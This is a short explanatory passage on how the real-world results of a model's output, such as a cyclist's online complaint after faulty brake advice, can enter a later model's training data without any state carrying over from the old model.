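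Training data can also record what happened when somebody acted on a model's output. If a cyclist follows a chatbot's instructions for adjusting a brake, finds that the brake now rubs against the wheel, and complains online, the complaint reports the outcome of an intervention. A later model trained on that complaint gets a lower next-token loss if it predicts that the brake will rub. The first model's output therefore affects later training through its consequences in the world, but only through what the cyclist chose to write about them. Developers usually start a new base model from random weights, so the network that learns from the complaint is usually not the one that gave the instructions. What happened to the brake can explain why the new model's training data includes some text about brakes, but not why any state inside the old model persisted.
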